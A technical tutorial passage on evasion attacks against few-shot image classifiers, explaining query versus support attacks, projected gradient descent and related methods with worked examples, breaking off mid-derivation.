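# Evasion attacks on few-shot learners: perturbing one test input after the model has adapted

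## Few-shot learning and evasion attacks: what the reader needs to know

In few-shot learning, a model learns new categories from a few labelled examples, typically one or five per category. An evasion attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a trained model misclassify it. Against a few-shot learner, the attacker waits until the model has adapted to its new categories, then alters one of the images it must classify.

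Standard image classifiers need large labelled datasets, which many fields lack. Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, gave the examples of drug discovery, where budgets limit how much biological data a campaign can gather, and the classification of rare animals. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, pointed to more sensitive uses of few-shot learning, including clinical risk assessment, glaucoma diagnosis and the identification of skin diseases. A confident wrong answer does harm in these settings, so it matters how easily an attacker can produce one.

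### A task with five classes and one example of each

Suppose a conservation group wants to tell five rare species of frog apart and has one labelled photograph of each. The five photographs and their labels form the *support set*. The number of classes is the *way* of the task and the number of support examples per class is its *shot*, so this is a 5-way 1-shot task. With five photographs of each species it would be a 5-way 5-shot task, and the support set would hold 25 images. The group also has a pile of new photographs without labels, and each of these is a *query*. Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, tested their learner with 15 queries per class, which would make 75 for the five frogs. (Security researchers also use "query" for a request that an attacker sends to a model; "model call" is a less ambiguous name for that.)

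The learner works in two steps. In the first, *adaptation*, it uses the support set to produce a classifier for these five frog species. Oldewage and colleagues write this step as ψ = g(x, y), where x stands for the support images, y for their labels, g for the adaptation procedure and ψ for the resulting parameters. In the second step, the adapted classifier, f(·, ψ), assigns each query one of the five labels. Its parameters no longer change, so an attacker who perturbs a query faces a fixed classifier, much like one trained in the ordinary way.

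Guessing at random gets 20% of the queries right, or 15 of the 75. Accuracy on few-shot tasks should be judged against that figure. A learner that labels half of the queries correctly does two and a half times as well as chance, though the same accuracy would be poor for a modern image classifier. An attack can push accuracy well below 20% because it steers the classifier away from the right answer. The five classes are much harder to tell apart in some tasks than in others, so experimenters average over many tasks. Bertinetto and colleagues used 10,000 for each figure they reported.

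### Meta-training

A deep network trained only on the five frog photographs would memorise them. Simply retraining a model on so little data makes it overfit severely, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, called the key difficulty of the field. The usual remedy is to prepare the model beforehand on many small practice tasks, so that it becomes good at adapting. This preparation is called *meta-training*, and each practice task is an *episode*.

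In each episode, the training program picks some classes at random from a large labelled collection and draws a few images of each as the support set. It draws different images of the same classes as queries. The model adapts to the support set and classifies the queries. The program computes how the errors on the queries depend on the weights that all tasks share, and adjusts those weights to reduce the errors the model makes after adapting. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, describe this as two nested loops, with adaptation to one task as the inner loop and the update of the shared weights as the outer loop. The outer loop has to trace the error back through the adaptation step, so designers prefer adaptation procedures that are easy to differentiate.

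Meta-training uses many episodes. Lee and colleagues, for example, ran 60 rounds of 1,000 episodes each. They also followed the standard practice of using separate classes for meta-training, tuning and the final test, so a model tested on certain frog species has seen no labelled examples of them before the test. Practice tasks can differ from the test in other ways. Snell and colleagues got better results on 5-way tests when each practice task contained 20 or 30 classes, and they conjectured that harder tasks force the network to make finer distinctions.

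### How five learners adapt

Most few-shot image classifiers have two parts. The *backbone* is a deep network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The *head* is a small classifier that turns those features into a label. Learners differ mainly in which of these parts they adapt using the support set.

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, adapts all of the network's weights, in both the backbone and the head. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) used meta-training to find initial weights from which one or a few steps of ordinary gradient descent on the support set give a good classifier.

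Prototypical Networks (ProtoNets) keep the backbone fixed during adaptation. They average the features of each class's support images to get one "prototype" per class, then give each query the label of the nearest prototype. In a 1-shot task, the prototype of a frog species consists of the features of its single photograph.

R2-D2, the learner of Bertinetto and colleagues, also freezes the backbone after meta-training, but it fits a new linear head to each task by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. A formula gives the solution directly, without an iterative search. The support set in a 5-way 1-shot task has only five images, so the most demanding computation is inverting a 5-by-5 matrix, even though each image has more than 72,000 features.

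MetaOptNet, from Lee and colleagues, takes the same approach with a support vector machine (SVM) as its head. An SVM places the boundary between classes to leave a wide margin on either side. Its fitting problem has a single best solution, which a standard solver finds.

In CNAPs (conditional neural adaptive processes), a second network, trained during meta-training, takes the support set as input and generates the parameters for the new task, so nothing is fitted at test time. Oldewage and colleagues worked mostly with a variant, Simple CNAPs, which has a ProtoNet-type head and uses some of the generated parameters to scale and shift the backbone's internal features. The backbone changes from task to task only through these few parameters.

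These differences affect computing time. On a single graphics processor, Bertinetto and colleagues ran three learners with backbones of equal width on 10,000 tasks, each 5-way and 1-shot. ProtoNets took 24 seconds, R2-D2 took 57 seconds and MAML took 6 minutes 35 seconds.

### The image benchmarks

Research on attacks against these learners uses the same image datasets as research on their accuracy. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn once by 20 different people. Researchers shrink the drawings to 28 × 28 pixels and usually count rotated copies as extra classes. The miniImageNet dataset contains 60,000 colour photographs in 100 classes, sampled from the much larger ImageNet and reduced to 84 × 84 pixels. Researchers usually use 64 of the classes for meta-training, 16 for tuning and 20 for testing.

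Bertinetto and colleagues introduced CIFAR-FS because Omniglot had become too easy and models could still need hours of training on miniImageNet. They sampled it from CIFAR-100, whose photographs are only 32 × 32 pixels. META-DATASET combines several image datasets and has much larger tasks. Oldewage and colleagues note that its support sets can contain as many as 500 images.

The table gives *clean accuracy*, the share of unperturbed queries that a learner labels correctly, on 5-way 1-shot tasks. Bertinetto and colleagues compiled the figures.

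| Benchmark | MAML | ProtoNets | R2-D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| miniImageNet | 48.7% | 47.4% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-FS | 58.9% | 55.5% | 65.4% |

Small accuracy gaps between learners deserve little weight, because reported results for the same learner can differ. Snell and colleagues' own result for ProtoNets on miniImageNet was 49.4%, two points above the figure in the table. The number of examples matters far more. On the same benchmark, R2-D2 rose from 51.8% with one example per class to 68.4% with five.

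### Where evasion attacks come from

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. Spammers misspelt suspicious words and padded their messages with innocent ones as soon as filters began to learn from word counts. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field's first decade, researchers first tried to evade statistical spam filters and malware detectors between 2004 and 2006, using tricks devised for each case. They also developed systematic attacks, but only against linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence. Researchers then came to think that nonlinear classifiers might be safer.

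In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues introduced a general method that treats evasion as a search (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, posted in 2017). The attacker starts with a malicious sample and looks within a set distance of it for the version that the classifier scores as most innocent. The search uses gradient descent, so it works on any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input. The attacker seeks the most innocent score, rather than just crossing the decision boundary, because a defender could catch samples that barely cross it by slightly adjusting the threshold.

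Spam was a motivating example, but the experiments used handwritten digits and malware. The digit test altered the pixels of a 3 until a linear SVM classified it as a 7. The malware test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, which the detector classified by counting certain keywords in each file. Deleting content could break a file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. An attacker who did not know the detector and trained a substitute on 100 files did only slightly worse.

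The neural networks in this test looked much more robust, but this was misleading. Their scores were nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so gradient descent stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the malicious file towards known harmless ones, the attack evaded the networks too. A failed attack may therefore reflect a weak search and be little evidence that the model is robust. The same caution applies to every robustness figure for few-shot learners.

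In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the effect in deep image classifiers and named the altered images "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a label they had chosen. They got AlexNet, then a leading network, to classify assorted photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. That is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in a digital image, too small for the eye to notice.

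Two of their findings made this hard to dismiss as a quirk. First, adversarial changes reduced accuracy far more than random noise did. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half of the time under noise so heavy that people could barely read the images, whereas adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Second, the adversarial examples also caused errors in other models. When Szegedy and colleagues took digits crafted against one small network and tested them on another with fewer units, the second network got 20.3% of them wrong, but it made no errors on digits with somewhat larger random noise. Researchers call this effect *transfer*, and attacks on models that the attacker cannot inspect rely on it.

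*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to deep networks being too linear, whereas many people had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. A miniImageNet picture has 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 pixel values. Suppose a linear classifier's weights all have size 0.01, and every pixel value is shifted by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in whichever direction raises the score. Together, these tiny shifts raise the score by about 0.83. If the directions were random, the effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.006. This gap widens as the number of pixels grows, so a change that is invisible at every pixel can still have a large effect on the score.

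If that is right, an attacker hardly needs to search. In the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues computed once, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved every pixel by the same amount ε in the harmful direction. The largest change allowed to any pixel, here ε, is the *perturbation budget*. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple linear-type classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits and a stronger neural network 89.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a budget of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. These budgets are large, and people can still read the MNIST digits at 0.25 only because each pixel is practically either ink or paper. The same budget therefore means something different on Omniglot's pen strokes than on miniImageNet's photographs.

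The success of such a crude method is good evidence that linear behaviour is sufficient for adversarial examples, though it does not exclude other causes, some of which later researchers proposed. For example, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) mention in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that models may rely on patterns that predict the label but that people do not perceive. Theorists have also tried to establish how general the weakness is, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates. Attackers replaced the single step with many small ones. The best-known of these attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the usual test for few-shot learners.

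### Evasion and poisoning

The current definitions come from the attack taxonomy of NIST, the US standards agency (Vassilev et al., 2025), which classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage at which the attacker acts. In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies an input to the deployed model, after training has finished. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or modifies training data or tampers with the model's parameters.

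An evasion attacker needs control only over test inputs, and the attack affects only the model's outputs on the inputs that were altered. Poisoning requires influence over the training process, and its effects last as long as the model does. Some poisoning attacks degrade the model's overall performance. Others cause errors on a few chosen inputs, or train the model to make errors whenever a trigger pattern appears.

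NIST's taxonomy also classifies attackers by what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows the whole system, including the training data. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and read its outputs. White-box attackers are rare in practice, and Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst case. Real evasion attacks are often cruder. Vassilev and colleagues cite an examination of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. About 100 were adversarial, and their makers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of gradient-based optimisation.

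### The same distinction in a few-shot learner

Few-shot learning complicates this division by stage because the model keeps learning after deployment. Meta-training is over, but each new support set is training data for the classifier adapted from it. Oldewage and colleagues therefore redefined the two attacks by which data the attacker perturbs. Evasion becomes a *query attack*, in which the attacker perturbs a single query after the learner has adapted, to raise the adapted classifier's error on that query. In a *support attack*, the attacker perturbs support images before adaptation so that the learner builds a bad classifier. They count this as poisoning, even though meta-training ended long before, because the learner trains on the altered images.

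In the frog example, a query attack slightly changes the pixels of one of the 75 new pictures so that the classifier names the wrong species for it. The five labelled photographs stay the same, and the other 74 pictures get the same labels as before. In a support attack, the attacker alters one or more of the five labelled photographs, which may cause wrong answers for any of the 75 pictures and for future ones.

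An attacker's options depend on how the system gets its data. Someone who can only submit a picture for identification is limited to a query attack, while a volunteer who contributes reference photographs could attempt a support attack. The parameters ψ depend on the support set, so two groups that use the same published model with different reference photographs end up with different classifiers. A white-box query attacker must therefore know the support set as well as the model and its adaptation procedure, a requirement with no close counterpart in ordinary classifiers.

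## The attack as an optimisation problem, and how it is solved

A query attack is a search. Among all the changes to one query that stay within a small budget, the attacker looks for the one that makes the adapted classifier most wrong. Oldewage and colleagues write the problem as

maximise L(f(x* + δ, g(x, y)), y*) over δ, where every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε.

Here x* is the query as a list of pixel values, and δ lists the change to each pixel, so x* + δ is the altered picture. As before, g(x, y) stands for the parameters ψ that the learner computes from the support set. The classifier f gives each class a probability, and y* is the query's correct label.

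L is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y*. The loss is 0.11 if the classifier gives the right frog species a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gives it 1%. The attacker wants a wrong label, but the loss is a good substitute to optimise because it changes smoothly. The label changes only at a boundary, so it provides no useful gradient. In a 5-way task, a loss below 0.69 means that the right label has more than half of the probability, so the classifier predicts it. A loss above 1.61 means that the right label has less than a fifth, so the classifier predicts a different one.

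Goldblum and colleagues had already stated the same problem for few-shot learners in 2019, as the inner half of a larger one. In the inner half, which is all the attack needs, an attacker maximises the loss on each query. In the outer half, a defender chooses the shared weights that keep this maximum low. The two-sided form comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to ordinary classifiers.

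### What the attacker may change and must know

The attacker may change every pixel of one query by at most ε, and nothing else. This limits the max norm (ℓ∞) of the change, which is one of several ways to measure its size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also used the Euclidean distance (ℓ2), which permits a large change to a few pixels if the rest hardly move, and the number of changed pixels (ℓ0). They thought none of the three was a perfect measure of how similar two images look to people. Rotating a photograph by two degrees leaves it looking the same but changes many pixels by far more than any usual ε, so accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack does not measure robustness to rotation.

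A white-box attacker also needs to compute the loss and its gradient, which requires the classifier f, its adapted parameters ψ and a label. The attacker usually computes ψ from the support set, but an attacker who has stolen a copy of ψ doesn't need the support images.

### Where the label comes from

In experiments, the label y* comes with the dataset. A real attacker usually knows what their own picture shows, and one who doesn't can use the label the classifier gives to the unaltered query. There is also a separate argument for using that label.

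Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on attacked images, then tested it on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method using the true labels. The classifier was more accurate on these images than on clean ones. They concluded that the one-step attack changed each image so predictably that the network had learned to infer the true label from the change. They called this *label leaking* and recommended using the model's predicted label instead for one-step attacks. The effect disappeared with a multi-step attack, so it should not affect the multi-step attacks that are usual in few-shot work.

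The choice matters more for few-shot learners than for ordinary classifiers because few-shot learners are wrong more often. On 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, the learners described earlier get about half of the queries right. When the prediction is already wrong, an attack on the predicted label may correct it, so an attacker who wants errors should leave such queries unchanged. *Robust accuracy*, the share of queries that a learner still labels correctly when each is attacked within the budget, cannot exceed clean accuracy, because a query that the learner already gets wrong counts as a success for the attacker without any perturbation.

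In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label t. The objective becomes

minimise L(f(x* + δ, g(x, y)), t) over δ, with the same limit on δ.

The attacker now moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the loss for t, so the only changes to the algorithm are the label and a minus sign. Kurakin and colleagues often chose the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they had to sample 100 targets to find the easiest and hardest, but a 5-way task has only four wrong labels, so an attacker can try them all. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate way of attacking every target and keeping the result closest to the original input.

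### Why no derivative runs through the adaptation

Unlike meta-training, a query attack does not have to trace the error back through the adaptation step. To see why, write z = x* + δ for the altered picture. The chain rule gives two routes by which δ could affect the loss:

dL/dδ = ∂L/∂f · (∂f/∂z + ∂f/∂ψ · dψ/dδ).

The term ∂f/∂z is the direct effect of the picture on the classifier's output. The product ∂f/∂ψ · dψ/dδ is the effect of the picture on the classifier's parameters. But ψ = g(x, y) depends only on the support set, and the attacker has not touched that. Hence dψ/dδ = 0 and only the direct effect remains. (An attacker who perturbs the support images has to differentiate through g, and so may one who faces a learner that also uses the queries to adapt.)

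The attacker can therefore run the adaptation once and store ψ. Attacking all 75 frog queries with 100 steps each takes one adaptation and 7,500 gradient computations, each requiring one forward and one backward pass through the network. This holds for both ProtoNets and MAML, even though MAML may take ten gradient steps to adapt. No gradient needs to pass through the adaptation procedure, so it does not have to be differentiable, and a defender gains nothing against this attack by fitting the head with a solver that blocks gradients.

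### Projected gradient descent, line by line

Oldewage and colleagues solve the problem with projected gradient descent, which in effect minimises the negative of the loss. Their algorithm takes the query and its label, the support set, the budget ε, a step size γ, a number of steps T (also written L), and the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. With z as the working copy of the picture, the algorithm runs as follows.

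1. Draw a random change for each pixel, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Add these changes to x* to get z, and clip z to the pixel range. Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself.
3. Repeat T times:
   - Compute the gradient of L(f(z, g(x, y)), y*) with respect to z, and keep only its sign, which is +1 or −1 for each pixel.
   - Move every pixel by γ in the direction of its sign, and clip z to the pixel range.
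   - Compute the total change z − x*, clip each entry to between −ε and ε, and add the result back to x*.
4. Return z.

The random start moves the search away from x*, where the loss may be flat, and lets the attacker repeat the search with different outcomes.

If the loss is roughly linear near z and each pixel may move by up to γ, the sign of the gradient gives the best step. Even a pixel with a small slope contributes something, and moving it by the full γ doesn't limit how far the others can move. The best step therefore moves every pixel by the full γ, with the sign of its slope determining the direction. Under a Euclidean budget, the pixels share one allowance, and the best step is proportional to the gradient.

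The clip to the budget is the "projection" in the method's name, since it returns z to the nearest permitted picture. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that it is needed because, after a random start and with no restriction on the step size, the steps can carry z out of the budget. The two clips can be applied in either order, because x* is itself a valid picture and so the two permitted intervals for each pixel overlap.

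In both the preprint and the published version, the line that clips the perturbation to the budget contains a misprint. It adds the clipped perturbation to x, the symbol for the support images, instead of to x*, the test image.

Oldewage and colleagues set the step size to γ = rε/T, where r is a scaling factor. Their main experiment uses ε = 0.05, T = 100 and γ = 0.0015, so r = 3. A pixel can therefore move up to three times the budget in total. It needs at most twice the budget to cross its permitted interval, which leaves some steps for changes of direction. Goldblum and colleagues used fewer, larger steps. They took 20 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, which allows a total movement of five times the budget.

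Their version also stops as soon as the classifier gets the query wrong, while Oldewage and colleagues' always runs to the end. A misclassified query lowers measured accuracy equally under either version. Stopping early saves time but tends to leave the image just across the decision boundary, where a slight change to the classifier could undo the attack.

### A two-pixel example

A ProtoNet with no backbone is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose each picture has two pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and the pixels are the features. Class A has the support examples (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2), and class B has (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Averaging gives the prototypes (0.3, 0.3) for A and (0.7, 0.7) for B.

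The query is (0.4, 0.5) and its correct label is A. Its squared distances from the prototypes are

- to A: 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05
- to B: 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13

A is nearer, so the classifier is right, with a margin of 0.13 − 0.05 = 0.08. Both pixels of B's prototype are brighter than those of A's, so the attacker should brighten both. Adding ε to each pixel changes the squared distances to

- to A: (0.1 + ε)² + (0.2 + ε)² = 0.05 + 0.6ε + 2ε²
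- to B: (0.3 − ε)² + (0.2 − ε)² = 0.13 − ε + 2ε²

Subtracting cancels the ε² terms and leaves a margin of 0.08 − 1.6ε. The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.05, and any larger budget flips the label. At ε = 0.06, the query becomes (0.46, 0.56), with squared distances of 0.0932 to A and 0.0772 to B.

PGD finds the same picture. Suppose ε = 0.06, γ = 0.03, and the random start changes the two pixels by −0.03 and +0.02. The gradient is positive for both pixels at every point, so each step adds 0.03 to both before clipping.

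| Step | Picture after the clips | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.37, 0.52) | 0.0533 | 0.1413 | A |
| 1 | (0.40, 0.55) | 0.0725 | 0.1125 | A |
| 2 | (0.43, 0.56) | 0.0845 | 0.0925 | A |
| 3 | (0.46, 0.56) | 0.0932 | 0.0772 | B |

In step 2 the update moves the second pixel to 0.58, and the budget clip returns it to 0.56. After step 3 both pixels are at their limits and further steps change nothing. A ProtoNet turns distances into probabilities by applying a softmax to the negative squared distances. The loss computed from these probabilities has risen only from 0.654 to 0.701, but this is enough to change the predicted label, because with two classes the label changes at a loss of 0.693.

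Random noise of the same size would do worse. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.06 at random, the label flips only when both pixels move up, which happens one time in four.

### The general threshold, and why more pixels help the attacker

The calculation works for any number of pixels. Let a and b be the two prototypes. The margin after a change δ is

‖x* + δ − b‖² − ‖x* + δ − a‖² = margin before the attack + 2 δ · (a − b).

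The squared terms in δ cancel as before. To make the margin as small as possible, the attacker moves every pixel by the full ε towards b and away from a. Each pixel then reduces the margin by 2ε times the absolute difference between the prototypes at that pixel. The label flips when ε exceeds

margin / (2 × the sum of the absolute differences between the prototypes).

In the example this is 0.08 / (2 × 0.8) = 0.05. With more than two classes, the attacker computes a threshold for every wrong class and picks the smallest. The formula assumes that no pixel reaches the end of its range. If one does, the true threshold is somewhat higher.

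A large picture can help the attacker because the difference between two classes can be spread thinly over many pixels. Adding pixels does not by itself lower the threshold. If we copied each of the two pixels a hundred times, the margin and the sum would both grow a hundredfold, and the threshold would still be 0.05.

If the pictures of each class scatter around its prototype with normally distributed noise of a fixed size on every pixel, the error rate of a nearest-prototype classifier on unattacked pictures depends on the Euclidean distance between the prototypes, not on the number of pixels. The task therefore stays exactly as hard on clean pictures if the distance and the margin are the same as in the example but the difference is spread evenly over the 21,168 pixel values of a miniImageNet picture. The sum of the absolute differences, however, grows with the square root of the number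 of pixels, here by a factor of about 103, so the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0005. The smallest change that an ordinary image file can record, one brightness level, is about eight times larger than the attacker needs. Goodfellow and colleagues described this effect for linear classifiers.

A real ProtoNet measures distances between features, which a nonlinear backbone computes from the pixels. Near any given picture, each feature is still approximately a linear function of the pixels, so the threshold formula applies with the slope of the margin at each pixel in place of twice the prototype difference. The result is only an estimate because the slopes change as the picture changes. PGD takes many small steps so that it can recompute the slopes.

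### How close PGD comes to the worst case

PGD is certain to find the worst permitted picture in the two-pixel example, but it may miss it with a deep backbone, because the loss can have many separate peaks within the budget and the search may stop at a low one. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack may succeed on a query where PGD fails.

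Mądry and colleagues measured how serious this problem is for ordinary classifiers of digits and small photographs. They took five test images and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs ended at different images, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the losses at these peaks were similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks, which would make one run of PGD nearly as informative as a great many. They could not, however, rule out isolated higher peaks.

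Goldblum and colleagues trained an R2-D2 learner to resist attacks and tested it on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks. It got 31.52% of queries right under 20-step PGD with one random start and 30.31% with 20, so the extra starts lowered accuracy by about one point. On CIFAR-FS, accuracy rose from 44.80% with one start to 46.57% with 20. Extra starts cannot help the defender, so something else must have differed between those two runs, and gaps of a point or two between attacks are too small to interpret.

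PGD fails when the computer rounds the gradient to zero. A very small gradient is not a problem, because PGD discards the gradient's size. Rounding to zero can happen in a ProtoNet because it sums squared distances over thousands of features. Once the squared distance to the nearest prototype is smaller than the others by about a hundred, the probabilities of the other classes round to zero in single-precision arithmetic. The query then seems robust, even though the attacker only needs a different loss.

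### Other attacks

The one-step *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) maximises a linear approximation of the loss within the budget:

z = x* + ε · sign(gradient of L at x*).

In the two-pixel example this reaches (0.46, 0.56) immediately, because the margin there is linear. For deep networks the approximation becomes poor as ε grows. Kurakin and colleagues found that the error rate it caused on ImageNet stayed between 63% and 69% as they raised the budget from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, fooled the Inception v3 network on 72.3% of images with one step and on all of them with repeated steps. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also casts doubt on the theory behind the method. A network built from piecewise linear units divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each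 one. In the paper's experiments, a picture and its FGSM version lay in different regions, whereas they should share one if near-linearity explained adversarial examples. The path between them was also markedly less linear than a path in a random direction. FGSM is therefore best used as a quick lower estimate of the damage. Repeating it with small steps gives the *basic iterative method*, which is PGD without the random start.

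The *momentum* attack of Dong and colleagues has the same objective and limit as PGD but follows an accumulated gradient. At each step the attacker multiplies the previous total by a decay factor μ and adds the new gradient, divided by the sum of its absolute entries so that no single step dominates. The search starts at x* and takes T steps of size ε/T in the direction of the total's sign, so it stays within the budget without clipping to it. With μ = 0 the attack reduces to the basic iterative method. Accumulation keeps the search from reversing at every small fluctuation in the loss and can carry it past a poor local maximum. Its main benefit is that the altered pictures more often fool other models. An attacker with full access to the model gains little. In the tests by Goldblum and colleagues on their hardened learner, momentum left 31.87% of miniImageNet queries correct, against 30.31%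 for PGD with 20 starts. On CIFAR-FS it was clearly weaker than PGD, leaving 53.46% correct against 46.57%.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change that alters the label, with no budget set in advance. It approximates the classifier by a linear one at the current picture, computes the distance to the boundary with each other class, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Finally, it enlarges the change by 2% to push the picture over the boundary. Under the max norm, the distance to a boundary is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute slopes. For a ProtoNet without a backbone, this is exactly the threshold formula above, and one step suffices. The method uses the predicted label, so it doesn't need the true one. On two ImageNet networks, its changes were more than ten times smaller than those FGSM needed to fool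 the network on 90% of images. However, the search is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. It can also fail to change the label if it stops too soon. In tests by Goldblum and colleagues, an undefended R2-D2 learner still classified 7.91% of miniImageNet queries correctly after two iterations of DeepFool, but none after PGD.

The *Carlini-Wagner* attack also looks for a small change, but it combines distance and misclassification in one quantity:

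minimise (size of δ) + c · (highest score of any class other than t − score of t), where the bracket counts as zero once t is ahead.

The scores are those the network computes before the softmax. For a ProtoNet they are the negative squared distances, so with two classes the bracket is the same margin as in the worked example. To keep the pixels valid, Carlini and Wagner write each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and search over w. If the constant c is too small, the image hardly changes, and if it is too large, the search crosses the boundary with a bigger change than necessary. They look for the smallest c that works, and in their comparisons they tried 20 values for every image and ran 10,000 steps for each value. PGD with 100 steps takes about 2,000 times less computation.

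The attack uses scores rather than cross-entropy because, after a softmax, the slope of the probability is tiny near a confidently classified image and large near the decision boundary. Measured slopes ranged from about one millionth to one half, and no single value of c suits both. Using scores mattered for testing defences. Defensive distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on every image.

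FGSM, momentum and PGD attacks measure how many queries are misclassified within a fixed perturbation budget. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner give the size of the perturbation that changed each query's label. If the attack used the max norm, robust accuracy at any ε is the fraction of queries that were labelled correctly before the attack and needed a perturbation larger than ε.

### What a budget of 0.05 means

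A value of ε is meaningful only if the pixel scale is known. Image files store pixel values from 0 to 255, which programs usually convert to a range from 0 to 1, where one brightness level is 0.0039, or from −1 to 1, where it is 0.0078. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the GoogLeNet network with ε = 0.007, which corresponded to one brightness level on their scale but would be almost two on a scale from 0 to 1.

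Oldewage and colleagues rescaled their images to between −1 and 1 but give ε as a fraction of the whole range. Their ε = 0.1 therefore lets each pixel change by ±0.2, and ε = 0.05 allows ±0.1, or 12.75 of the 255 levels. The printed algorithm adds and clips ε directly, so running it on these pixels with ε = 0.05 would allow only half the intended change. Both ε and the step size have to be doubled first.

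| Source | ε as printed | Scale | Brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | 8/255 | fraction of range | 8 |
| Oldewage and colleagues | 0.05 | fraction of range | 12.75 |
| Oldewage and colleagues | 0.3 | fraction of range | 76.5 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, MNIST | 0.25 | 0 to 1 | 63.75 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 2 to 32 | 0 to 255 | 2 to 32 |

The budgets in few-shot research thus differ by almost a factor of ten, so accuracy at 0.3 is not comparable with accuracy at 8/255. Oldewage and colleagues used 0.3 in some of their support attacks and call it "mostly imperceptible", but on their stated scale it covers nearly a third of the range from black to white. At their largest value, ε = 1, an attacker could turn any picture into any other.

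Rounding matters most when the perturbation is small. Most attacks treat brightness as continuous, but a saved image stores whole brightness levels, so a budget of 12.75 levels is really 12. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely harms an FGSM attack with ε = 0.1. It can undo their own attack, which makes far smaller changes, so they round the result and then repair it by adjusting one pixel at a time. In one extreme case, they fooled Inception v3 by changing no more than the last binary digit of each pixel.

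The same ε also allows a larger total change on some benchmarks than on others. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255, the change to a 28 × 28 Omniglot drawing can have a Euclidean length of at most 0.88. The limit is 4.56 for a miniImageNet photograph, which has 27 times as many values.

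## How the learner's way of adapting changes the attack

PGD runs the same way against every few-shot learner, but the gradient it follows depends on how the learner used the support set. Suppose the adapted classifier gives each class k a score s_k and turns the scores into probabilities p_k with a softmax. Let y be the correct class of the query and j any wrong one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

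gradient of L = sum over the wrong classes j of p_j × gradient of (s_j − s_y).

Each attack step raises the wrong classes' scores relative to the correct class's score, giving the most weight to the most likely wrong class. A 5-way task has four such terms, one for each wrong class.

The learners compute their scores from the features φ(x) that the backbone extracts from a picture x. The Jacobian J lists how fast each feature changes with each pixel value. For a ProtoNet on miniImageNet, it has 1,600 rows, one per feature, and 21,168 columns, one per pixel value. For a direction v in feature space, Jᵀv gives how fast the features move along v as each pixel value changes. One backward pass computes Jᵀv, so the attacker never has to compute all 34 million entries of J.

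### Prototypes

A ProtoNet scores class k by the negative squared distance between the query's features and the prototype c_k. Snell and colleagues expanded this as

−‖φ(x) − c_k‖² = −φ(x)·φ(x) + 2c_k·φ(x) − c_k·c_k.

The first term is the same for every class and disappears when we subtract one score from another. The last doesn't depend on the picture. That leaves

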